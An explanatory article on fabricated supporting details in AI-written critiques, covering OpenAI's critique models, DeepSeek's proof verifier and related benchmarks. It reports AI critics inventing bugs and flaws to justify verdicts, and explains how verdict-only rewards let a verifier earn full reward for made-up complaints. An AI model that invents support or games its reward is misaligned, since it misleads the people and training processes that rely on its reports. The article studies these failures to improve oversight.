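# Fabricated supporting detail in critiques written by AI models

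## What a fabricated detail in a critique is

Language models assess a growing share of the work that people and other models produce. They grade answers, look for bugs in code, check proofs and review scientific papers. A model in this role is a critic, whether its developers call it a judge, a verifier or a reviewer, and the text it writes is a critique. A critique contains a verdict (a score, a preference between two answers, or a word such as "correct" or "flawed") and a rationale, which gives the reasons for the verdict.

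A fabricated detail is a specific, checkable claim in a rationale that is false or has no basis in the work or the world. Examples include a bug that is not in the code, a gap that is not in the proof, and a quotation that is not in the text. The term does not imply intent to deceive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, uses a different term, "evaluation hallucination", for invented flaws and for cases where a critic misdescribes an answer or alters the task.

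The Python function below, an invented example, should return the average of a list of scores. Python numbers list positions from 0.

```python
def average(scores):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(scores)):
        total += scores[i]
    return total / len(scores)
```

Suppose a critic writes four sentences about it.

| Sentence in the critique | What it is |
|---|---|
| "This function is flawed." | Verdict (right) |
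| "The loop starts at position 1, so it leaves out the first score." | True reason |
| "No comment explains what the function does." | Nitpick |
| "The last line divides by `len(scores) - 1`, which distorts the average." | Fabricated detail |

A true reason describes a real flaw that justifies the verdict, while a nitpick is a true complaint too minor to matter to it. The fourth sentence is false, and anyone can confirm this by reading the last line of the function, which divides by `len(scores)`. The check takes a few seconds in five lines of code, but longer in a large program, and longer still when the claim is about what happens as the program runs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an invented account of a program's execution is easy to make plausible to a reviewer who does not run the code.

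Counting such errors requires a unit. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) proposes splitting a critique into the smallest statements that make sense on their own and checking each one. Only two of the three statements in the rationale above are true, although its verdict is correct.

### Four combinations of verdict and support

A verdict can be right or wrong, and the support for it can be true or false. The table shows each combination with reasons that are all true or all false, but real rationales often mix the two, as the invented one does.

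| Verdict | Support | Example | Effect on verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | The critic calls the function flawed because the loop skips a score | Counts as correct |
| Right | False | The critic calls the function flawed because of the imaginary `- 1` | Counts as correct |
| Wrong | True | The critic calls a repaired version flawed because it has no comment | Counts as an error |
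| Wrong | False | The critic calls a repaired version flawed because of the imaginary `- 1` | Counts as an error |

Critics are usually scored on verdict accuracy, the share of their verdicts that are right. This score depends only on the verdicts, so a critic that finds the real bug every time and one that invents a bug every time can have the same accuracy if they flag the same pieces of code.

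Several recent studies have measured how often correct verdicts come with bad support. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) put known flaws, called planted errors, into 32 programs that simulate physical systems such as heat flow, so that critiques could be checked against them. Two Gemini models read each program, could run tests on it, and gave a verdict with a short justification. A stronger model compared the justifications for 488 correct "invalid" verdicts with the sound and the corrupted code. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, 21% of justifications made a false claim about the code and 31% missed every planted error. For the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, false claims fell to between 3.2% and 4.9%, depending on the reasoning setting. A human expert rechecked ten of the older model's justifications and found false claims in four, while the grading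 model had found them in six, so the 21% may be somewhat high.

In one of these cases, the fabricated detail was an explanation for a true observation. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a corrupted simulation, found that it soon produced values that were not numbers, and correctly called it invalid. It then attributed the failure to a probable error in the shock speed calculation, but that calculation was identical to the one in the sound version. The actual defect was a reversed sign elsewhere, which the critique did not mention.

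Security research gives larger figures, though they cover more than fabrication. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 114 known software vulnerabilities and their patched versions, and found flawed reasoning behind 30.3% of correct verdicts. They counted reasoning as flawed if the stated cause didn't match the verified one, so vague explanations failed as well as invented ones. In their opening example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed the wrong line, and described the line with the bug as "good practice". A developer who followed that report would probably have left the vulnerability in place.

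A critique can also name the right type of flaw and still get the details wrong. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that uses a piece of memory after releasing it. The critic identified this type of flaw, but it relied on an outdated comment instead of the code beneath it, so it put the release in the wrong place and identified a harmless line as the bug. A second model, asked to check the reasoning, was misled by the same comment. Across their experiments, Hu and colleagues found reasoning flaws as often behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones.

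Scoring the rationale only where the verdict is right solves part of the problem, but the score then leaves out how often the verdict is wrong. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored seven critics this way on choosing the better of two answers. On a hard set of questions, 75% of GPT-4o-mini's right choices came with a rationale that identified the relevant error, though this figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 25% to 100%. But the model seldom chose correctly. Multiplying verdict accuracy by the share of right verdicts with good support gives the share of all items that had both, which was 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

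### Faults that are not fabrication

A critique can be poor without containing anything invented. The critic of the averaging function, for example, did not notice that it divides by zero when the list is empty. Such an omission makes a critique incomplete but doesn't make any statement in it false. A superficial reason, such as "The function needs more testing," is also true, but it would fit almost any piece of work.

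Faulty inference is harder to distinguish from fabrication, because it also produces a false claim that can be checked. The critic starts from something that is in the work and draws a conclusion that does not follow, as in "the loop skips a score, so the average always comes out too low". (It comes out too high if the skipped score is negative.) A detail counts as fabricated only if the critic has misdescribed the work itself, rather than reasoned badly from an accurate description.

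A critique can also give accurate reasons for a verdict that the critic reached in some other way. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared critics that wrote their critique before the verdict with critics that wrote it afterwards. A critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, yet in seven of eight settings an auditing model found that the later critiques supported their verdicts more often than the earlier ones did. Agreement between reasons and verdict is therefore weak evidence that the reasons produced the verdict.

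People who read critiques closely have arrived at similar divisions. In Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, a benchmark of 35 models on nine kinds of task, human annotators drew up a list of the ways in which critiques fail. Six of the entries apply to the critique of a single answer:

- it misses errors;
- it lacks useful suggestions for revision;
- it treats correct content as wrong;
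- it contains errors of its own;
- it is correct but complex;
- it is wordy, repetitive or irrelevant.

Fabricated details fall under the third and fourth entries, which also cover other mistakes, such as arithmetic slips. Missed errors and missing suggestions were the most frequent failures, so critics in that data omitted things more often than they fabricated them.

Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller count in *Setting The Table with Intent*. They asked GPT-4o to criticise the column headings of tables that compare research papers, and one of the team read 25 of the critiques. Six were generic, five contained incorrect reasoning and five contained factual errors. One of the factual errors was a complaint that a table did not address the challenges of using smart sensors, when it had a column on those challenges that mentioned smart sensors in its definition. An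 example of incorrect reasoning was advice to merge two existing columns because they overlapped, when one covered applications and the other open problems. One person's reading of 25 critiques cannot establish a rate, but it does show that a person can tell the categories apart on real material.

A critique can also be useful despite false details. The rating guide in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) separates correctness, the proportion of a critique that is right, from strength. A critique can have the highest possible strength and still contain wrong statements, but one that is wrong throughout has no strength. The critique of the averaging function would score well on strength, because the skipped score is a decisive objection regardless of what the critic wrote about the last line.

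### Three uses of a critique

The damage a fabricated detail does depends on how the critique is used. Critiques have three main uses, and in each one the critique serves as an oversight signal, which is information that people or a training process use to decide whether a model's output is good.

When a person reads a critique, they have to decide what to believe. OpenAI built CriticGPT to critique code for human readers, and it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. The reader then either spends time checking the report or acts on a false claim.

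A critique can also go back to a model, with an instruction to revise the work. Here nobody need read it at all.

Finally, developers can turn a critique into a reward for training another model. The basic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which assigns a reward *r* to any answer. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's reward rises above B's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only people could supply reliable comparisons at first. Once models improved,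 developers began to replace human data with far cheaper model-written data.

In one set-up, studied by Zhang and colleagues, the critic fills the human role by working through a list of weighted criteria and giving a true-or-false verdict on each. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. The wording of the critique isn't part of this calculation, so a fabricated detail changes the reward only if it changes a verdict, which can happen when the critic writes its reasons first. Zhang and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why training generally worked best when the critic gave its verdict before its critique, especially with the weaker of their two critics.

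A critic can be trained with rewards for reaching the right verdict, regardless of its reasons. An invented flaw then gets the same reward as a real one if the verdict is right. DeepSeek's researchers identified this loophole in their own proof verifier.

The best-known evidence that false criticism can be harmless comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had a model answer a harmful request, criticise its own answer and then rewrite it. In samples from their largest model, they found that the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. In the paper's example, the request is for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The second revision begins by stating that stealing is unethical and illegal, yet the model then criticises it for not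 pointing out that theft is illegal. This baseless criticism leads only to another refusal in slightly different words.

The same paper suggests why inaccurate critiques did so little harm. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, the large models did about equally well. The instruction to revise already included removing harmful content, so the revision did not depend much on the critique's accuracy.

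The quality of a critique matters more when the revision has to rely on it. Lan and colleagues had models revise answers to mathematics and programming problems. Of the revised answers, 14.4% passed with no feedback, 13.0% with the model's own feedback, and 43.7% with feedback that people had checked and edited. On tasks such as translation and summarising, the models' own feedback helped a little. Padmakumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o's critiques slightly lowered the quality of the tables it revised, whereas critiques written with access to the correct answer raised it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on medical and scientific questions, one round of feedback improved the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. None of these averages isolates the effect of false details, since bad feedback can also be vague or incomplete.

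### An illustrative calculation

A critic can correctly judge that an answer is flawed but name a flaw that isn't there. As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, suppose that 20% of answers are flawed, with one flaw each. A critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and mistakenly flags 15% of the sound ones. Each flag names one supposed flaw. When the critic flags a flawed answer, it names the real flaw 70% of the time.

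| Out of 1,000 answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Flawed answers that the critic flags (80% of 200) | 160 |
| Sound answers that the critic flags (15% of 800) | 120 |
| All flags | 280 |
| Flags that name a real flaw (70% of 160) | 112 |

The critic judges 840 of the 1,000 answers correctly, an accuracy of 84%. It flags 160 flawed answers and passes 680 sound ones. Of its 280 flags, 160 (57%) fall on flawed answers, but only 112 (40%) name a real flaw.

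Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is 40% here. Recall, the share of real flaws that the critic reports, is 56% (112 of 200). Counting every flag on a flawed answer as a success would raise precision to 57% and recall to 80%.

The difference comes from 48 flags on flawed answers that name something other than the flaw. Some of these could be nitpicks or generalities rather than fabrications. They don't help a reader find the flaw, and may waste the reader's time. Verdict-only training rewards them as much as the 112 flags that name the real flaw. If the critic learned to name the real flaw every time, the share of useful flags would rise from 40% to 57%, but its accuracy would stay at 84%.

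The outcome also depends on how common flaws are. If only 5% of answers are flawed and the critic behaves as before, then out of every 1,000 answers it flags 40 flawed ones and about 143 sound ones. Accuracy rises slightly to 85%, but the share of flags that name a real flaw drops to 15%.

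## Invented bugs in OpenAI's critique models

OpenAI trained critique models in 2022 and 2024 to help the people who grade its models' answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on these graders, and OpenAI's researchers expected them to miss more errors as the answers became harder to check. A critique model can help them if the errors it points out are real.

### Critiques of summaries

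In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3-style language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. The models learned by imitating paid contractors, called labellers, who wrote more than 15,000 critiques of summaries.

Labellers wrote critiques only when they had found a flaw. In the training examples, each critique came after a question asking whether anything was wrong with the summary, answered "Yes". To get a critique later, the researchers supplied the "Yes" themselves, and the model went on to name a flaw even if the summary was perfect.

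The researchers handled this with two scores. One estimated whether the summary had any flaw, which could decide whether to ask for a critique. The other, the helpfulness score, estimated whether a given critique was valid and useful. To compute it, they asked the model whether the critique was valid and useful, then divided the probability it gave to "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". DeepSeek later used a similar check on a critique's claims, called meta-verification, in training its proof verifier.

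In the main experiment, labellers listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the best model, sorted by helpfulness score. The assisted labellers found about 50% more faults. They found something to criticise in 78% of the summaries written by the model and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unassisted labellers.

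Labellers who accepted false critiques would produce the same pattern. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had some labellers write misleading summaries with a planted error and then judge the critiques that other labellers submitted.

| Critiques of misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the planted error | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
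| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The help did not make labellers much less accurate, since the share of valid critiques hardly changed. But they submitted more critiques, so the numbers of valid and invalid ones both rose. More than a quarter of the critiques from people working alone were also invalid.

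These figures describe what labellers chose to submit. The paper also includes the model's raw critiques of ten randomly chosen answers, each with a labeller's judgement. Labellers rejected 31 of the 70 critiques (44%) as unhelpful. The sample is small, and "unhelpful" is a broader category than "false". For example, one rejected critique was that a summary about the archaeologist Noël Oakeshott left out her father's opposition to her marriage, and he did oppose it.

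Other rejected critiques were plainly wrong. One summary misspelled "principles" as "principals". All five critiques found the misspelled word and three corrected it properly, but two invented wrong fixes, one advising adding an "l" and the other an "a". The helpfulness score separated them well, with 0.58 or more for the right corrections and about 0.15 or less for the wrong ones. It did worse on a question about how a character died, where the labeller rejected the two highest-scoring critiques.

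Labellers may not have checked every suggestion closely. In an earlier trial, they spent an average of 6.3 minutes per summary whether they saw eight critiques or none. The suggestions may have saved as much time as they took to check, but careless acceptance could also explain the result.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models were better at recognising a poor summary than at stating what was wrong with it, and the gap did not close in larger models. A model can therefore be right that a summary is flawed but unable to identify the flaw, and if it must name one anyway, it may well invent it.

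### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-family model that reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. This is a serious security hole, since the function would accept files from "/safedir2", for example. CriticGPT also warned that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other issues in this code.

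The training went as follows:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to plant subtle bugs in it, and describes each bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs harder to find.
3. The same contractor rates four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
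4. The contractors' overall rankings train a reward model, which then trains the critic through reinforcement learning.

Raters used scales from 1 to 7 to judge whether the critique named the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and how concise it was. They judged separately whether it contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one "fake problem", which the paper elsewhere calls a hallucinated bug. They gave an overall rating last.

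OpenAI trained the reward model only on contractors' overall rankings of critiques. It told contractors to favour accurate critiques, so an invented bug should lower a critique's rank, but only if the contractor notices it, and only to the extent that the contractor minds. McAleese and colleagues imagine one critique that correctly explains a serious bug but adds a false claim, and another that contains only two minor quibbles. They consider the first arguably more useful. A reward model trained on choices like this will still give a high score to a critique with some invention if it also finds a real bug.

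### Why the bugs had to be planted

One reason not to collect ratings on ordinary ChatGPT answers, without planted bugs, was that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims in a critique. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes to write a critique of their own. Even so, they sometimes didn't know enough about particular software libraries.

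One of the paper's sample critiques shows the difficulty. It concerns a short program, written by a person, that encrypts and decrypts messages. CriticGPT made two specific complaints:

- The program discards a tag that would reveal whether anyone had altered the message.
- The program imports the pycryptodome library under the name "Crypto" instead of the library's preferred name, "Cryptodome", which risks a clash with an older library.

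According to the caption, at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but it doesn't identify which. The code shows that the complaint about the tag is correct, so the complaint about the name is more likely to be the hallucinated one. A clash with the older library is possible, but pycryptodome normally uses the name "Crypto", and "Cryptodome" belongs to a sister package, pycryptodomex. A reviewer can't discover this by reading the program.

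A planted bug gives contractors a firm basis for judging a critique, because they know what it should contain. Contractors agreed with each other much more often about whether a critique named the planted bug than about its other qualities. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without any planted bugs did far worse in automated tests, and the team suspects that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model.

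Without a known bug, contractors can also overlook what a critique has missed or be swayed by its style. Many ordinary answers contain no severe flaw, so a critic learns little from them.

A contractor can use the description of a planted bug to check only the part of a critique about that bug. If CriticGPT names the planted bug and three other problems, the contractor has to investigate those three without help. Planted bugs therefore measure recall much more reliably than precision.

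The bugs that contractors planted are, on average, harder to spot and more severe than the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that contractors rarely planted. For this reason, OpenAI also tested it on natural bugs, which contractors had already found in ordinary ChatGPT answers.

### The search for longer critiques

Reinforcement learning alone produced a cautious critic, whose claims were more often right but which missed more. To get longer critiques, the team added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It begins by making the model open a quotation from the answer, so that the model has to comment on something. The model writes four versions, and the reward model picks the best two. The search then forces another quotation onto each of these, again with four versions, and repeats this for a total of four rounds. This gives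 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The search returns the one with the highest value of

reward score + *w* × number of highlighted passages,

where *w* is a weight that the researchers choose.

In a hypothetical example, one critique has two highlighted passages and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five passages and a score of 0.4. The shorter critique has the higher total when *w* is 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), but the longer one does when *w* is 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). The weight therefore determines how large a drop in the reward model's estimate of quality the search accepts for each additional comment.

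Like the "Yes" in the 2022 experiments, the forced quotation makes the model name a problem whether or not it has found one. The reward model is the safeguard against this. Candidates from the early rounds remain eligible, so it can still score a short critique highest if the later comments are poor.

McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which gave critiques with two, three, four and five highlighted passages on average. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims. Models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones.

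Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. The contractors recorded whether a critique contained *at least one* fake problem, and a longer critique has more chances to contain one. Suppose that every comment has a 25% chance of naming the main bug and a 10% chance of being invented, and that the comments are independent of each other. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

| Comments in the critique | Chance of naming the main bug | Chance of at least one invented bug |
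|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 19% |
| 3 | 58% | 27% |
| 4 | 68% | 34% |
| 5 | 76% | 41% |

The critic in this table invents one comment in ten in every row, yet the share of critiques with an invented bug more than doubles. A real critic may invent a larger share of its later comments if it lists its most certain findings first.

Better training can improve both sides of the trade-off. Without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. The production version of ChatGPT, which had far more training, could be more comprehensive than CriticGPT without the search. But when the team applied the search to production ChatGPT, it never reached high precision.

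McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance is best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the results, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better ratings, but said it might not, because critics may introduce their own biases and a consistent bias in the ratings can harm the model trained on them. A critic that regularly invented the same bug in the same kind of code would introduce such a bias.

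### People, models and teams

For natural bugs, OpenAI compared critiques from four sources. In the human-model teams, a contractor started from a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, change, delete or add to them.

| Source of the critique | Comprehensiveness | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Well below the teams | Fewest |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | More than contractors alone, fewer than CriticGPT |
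| CriticGPT alone | Above ChatGPT | Fewer than ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT alone | Below CriticGPT | Most |

Contractors in the teams often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Most of the teams' improvement over CriticGPT therefore probably came from deleting comments. At a similar level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than models alone.

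Readers did not seem to value this much. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unassisted contractors 62.8% of the time and the teams' critiques 60.4% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Either they did not notice the invented bugs or they did not mind them much.

The paper's comparison also can't show how many bugs CriticGPT invented, because it combines fake problems with nitpicks, although the form asked about them separately. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), charts hallucinated problems alone, and there the teams again produced fewer than CriticGPT. Neither document states a rate in its text, but McAleese and colleagues describe the absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as "still quite high".

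OpenAI also acknowledges in the announcement that trainers sometimes labelled answers wrongly after seeing hallucinations in critiques. These wrong labels could end up in the data that trains the next model. OpenAI does not give a number for these errors.

### Answers already rated flawless

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. The version of CriticGPT without the search critiqued each answer, and where it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating in only 6% of cases.

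This is good evidence that the critic found real errors that people had missed, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover all answers rated flawless. No one had planted errors in these answers, so there was no independent record of what was wrong with them, and a false critique that persuaded a contractor counted as a success. Saunders and colleagues had already warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor one.

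In the other 76% of flagged cases, the contractor did not find a problem of that size. Some of those critiques probably described small but real faults and others described nothing real, but the paper doesn't separate the two. Ranking the critiques by reward score helped, because high-scoring ones were more likely to reveal a problem and less likely to contain a hallucination.

The critics did poorly in a test where the right answer was known. The team collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. An early critic of about GPT-4's size gave them no significant help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that it could not spot the real bugs. It had one attempt at each critique, whereas the team had sampled ChatGPT many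 times to get a working solution.

Invented bugs are especially damaging in a set-up like this. If the critic names a serious bug in each solution, the one in the working solution is almost certainly false, and the contractor has to work out which solution works, the task the critic was supposed to make easier.

### OpenAI's later code reviewer

OpenAI has since used critics on a much larger scale. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check, and present automated review as one of several safeguards. Trębacz had earlier devised the search procedure for CriticGPT.

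According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary by a software company, the developers favoured precision over recall this time, because users lose trust in a reviewer that raises false alarms. The reviewer runs on GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and can search the whole codebase and run code. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) reported that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive.

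Neither figure is a rate of false alarms. A programmer may ignore a true comment because the problem is too small to fix, or change correct code because a false comment seemed convincing.

### Whether a checker can find the bad reason

A person or a second model can check a critique before anyone acts on it, but this is harder when the critique's verdict is right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of questions and solutions in which experts marked the errors. The subjects include medicine, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language.

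The programming collection has 648 problems. About half come with a correct solution written by a person, and the rest with a version in which the March 2023 release of GPT-4 had planted a bug. The same model then wrote two arguments about each solution, one that it was correct and one that it was flawed. Two programmers examined each argument for false, illogical or misleading statements. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, just under half.

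Recchia and colleagues deliberately kept planted bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice, so this figure is not its ordinary error rate. They then told GPT-4, correctly, that the program contained a bug and asked it to point out the bug it had just missed. The figure also covers more than fabrication.

In a later version of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight other models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, could identify what was wrong with such arguments.

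| Argument to be checked | Best model named the fault | Single programmer named the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | 77% | 60% |
| Right verdict, bad reasons | 40% | 26% |

The best model in both rows was probably OpenAI's o3, since it led on the programming tests. Both people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments with correct conclusions. Such errors are harder to catch because there is no wrong conclusion to show that an earlier step failed.

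The low scores in the second row exaggerate the problem somewhat. A Claude model decided whether each answer matched one expert's description of the fault, so a checker that found a different real fault got no credit. Programmers also rarely agreed on these arguments, which suggests that many of the arguments had several faults or disputable ones.

On science questions in the same study, GPT-4o distinguished correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at identifying the error. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct solution for comparison, it identified the first error in 79%. A correct solution, like the description of a planted bug, gives the checker something to test a claim against, but o3's answer still differed from the experts' in the other 21%.

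## Invented flaws in DeepSeek's proof verifier

OpenAI relied on contractors to notice invented bugs. Later, in November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a critic for mathematical proofs, trained with a reward meant to discourage it from inventing flaws.

Proofs are hard to grade automatically. If a problem has a numerical answer, developers can reward a model for reaching the right number. But a model sometimes reaches it by bad reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, without a correct solution for comparison.

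### The first reward

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws it finds, and gives the proof one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous;
- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details;
- 0 if the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

For training data, the team collected 17,503 problems from a competition mathematics website, generated proofs with one of DeepSeek's models, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs on the same scale. Reinforcement learning then gave each critique this reward:

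reward = format × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|),

where *s′* is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's. The format term is 1 if the critique contains certain set phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. The other term is 1 when the two scores match, 0.5 when they are half a point apart, and 0 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Shao and colleagues recognised that when training rewards only the verdict, a verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the flaws.

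As an invented example, take the problem of proving that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. A model offers this proof:

> *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even, so the product is divisible by 6.

The proof leaves out the fact that one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3, so it shows only that the product is divisible by 2. Suppose an expert treats this as an omitted detail and gives the proof a score of 0.5.

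The verifier also gives 0.5, but its only complaint is that the factorisation fails for negative numbers. That is false, since it holds for every *n*. The reward is still 1 × (1 − |0.5 − 0.5|) = 1, the same as for a critique that points out the missing multiple of 3. If the verifier finds the real gap but treats it as fatal, it scores the proof 0 and earns only 0.5, less than it earns with the false complaint.

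### Sound proofs and uncertain verifiers

The loophole exists only when the proof has a flaw. An expert scores a sound proof 1, so a verifier that invents a flaw in it will normally score it 0.5 or 0 and receive the same number as its reward. The exception is a verifier that makes a false complaint but still scores the proof 1, and so loses no reward.

However, when the verifier is uncertain whether a proof is sound, the first reward favours the middle score, because 0.5 is never more than half a point from the expert's score. Suppose that, among proofs that the verifier can't distinguish, 30% have a fatal flaw, 30% have a minor flaw and 40% are sound. The average reward would be 0.45 for a score of 0, 0.65 for a score of 0.5, and 0.55 for a score of 1.

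The middle score earns the most reward on average, even though "sound" is the most likely answer. A verifier that gives 0.5 needs a minor flaw to justify it, and if it hasn't found one, inventing one doesn't reduce its reward. The gap that Saunders and colleagues found between recognising poor work and naming its flaws makes such inventions more likely.

### Meta-verification

DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, a second check that asks whether the flaws named in a critique exist and justify its score. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's critiques, and the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. The rating rules put most weight on the reported flaws:

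- A critique gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are false.
- It gets 0.5 if some are real and some are false.
- It also gets 0.5 if all of them are real but the critique describes something inaccurately, or its score doesn't fit the flaws.
- Otherwise it gets 1.

The meta-verifier judges only the flaws a critique reports, so a critique that reports none can get 1 even if the proof contains obvious errors. Missed flaws still reduce the reward through the score term.

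The new reward multiplies the old one by this rating. The table shows the recalculated rewards for the example, in which the expert gave the proof 0.5, assuming that the meta-verifier applies the rules exactly.

| Critique of the divisibility proof | Old reward | Rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing multiple of 3, gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes only the false complaint about negative numbers, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
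| Makes both complaints, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names the missing multiple of 3 but calls it fatal, gives 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reports no flaw, gives 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Because the terms are multiplied, a critique that gives the right score but invents a complaint earns nothing instead of the full reward if it is rated 0.

Under the new reward, approving this flawed proof earns as much as finding the real gap and adding a false complaint, and twice as much as finding the gap and overrating it. In the earlier example of the uncertain verifier, inventing a minor flaw now earns nothing, while approving the proof still earns 0.55 on average. As a side effect, the reward therefore encourages a verifier to approve a proof if it suspects a flaw but can't find it. Shao and colleagues report that the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, which is evidence against a large shift towards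 approval, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

The meta-verifier lists problems with a critique before rating it, but its training rewarded only its format and how close its rating came to the expert's. The problems it lists could therefore be false too. That matters less than it does for the verifier, because only the meta-verifier's rating is used in the verifier's reward.

### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

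Meta-verification raised the average rating of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation. The meta-verifier gave these ratings and had also supplied the training reward. Training a model on a grader's ratings tends to raise them whether or not the work improves, so the average would also have risen if the verifier had learned to write false complaints that the meta-verifier accepts. Ratings by mathematicians before and after the change would have shown whether the critiques improved, but the paper reports none.

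The average also doesn't show how often the verifier invented flaws. An average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of critiques contained only false flaws, or that 30% mixed true flaws with false ones or described something inaccurately. Critiques that report no flaws will mostly get 1, so the average for those that report flaws was probably lower. For example, if half the critiques reported no flaws and all scored 1, the other half would have averaged 0.70 before the change and 0.92 after it.

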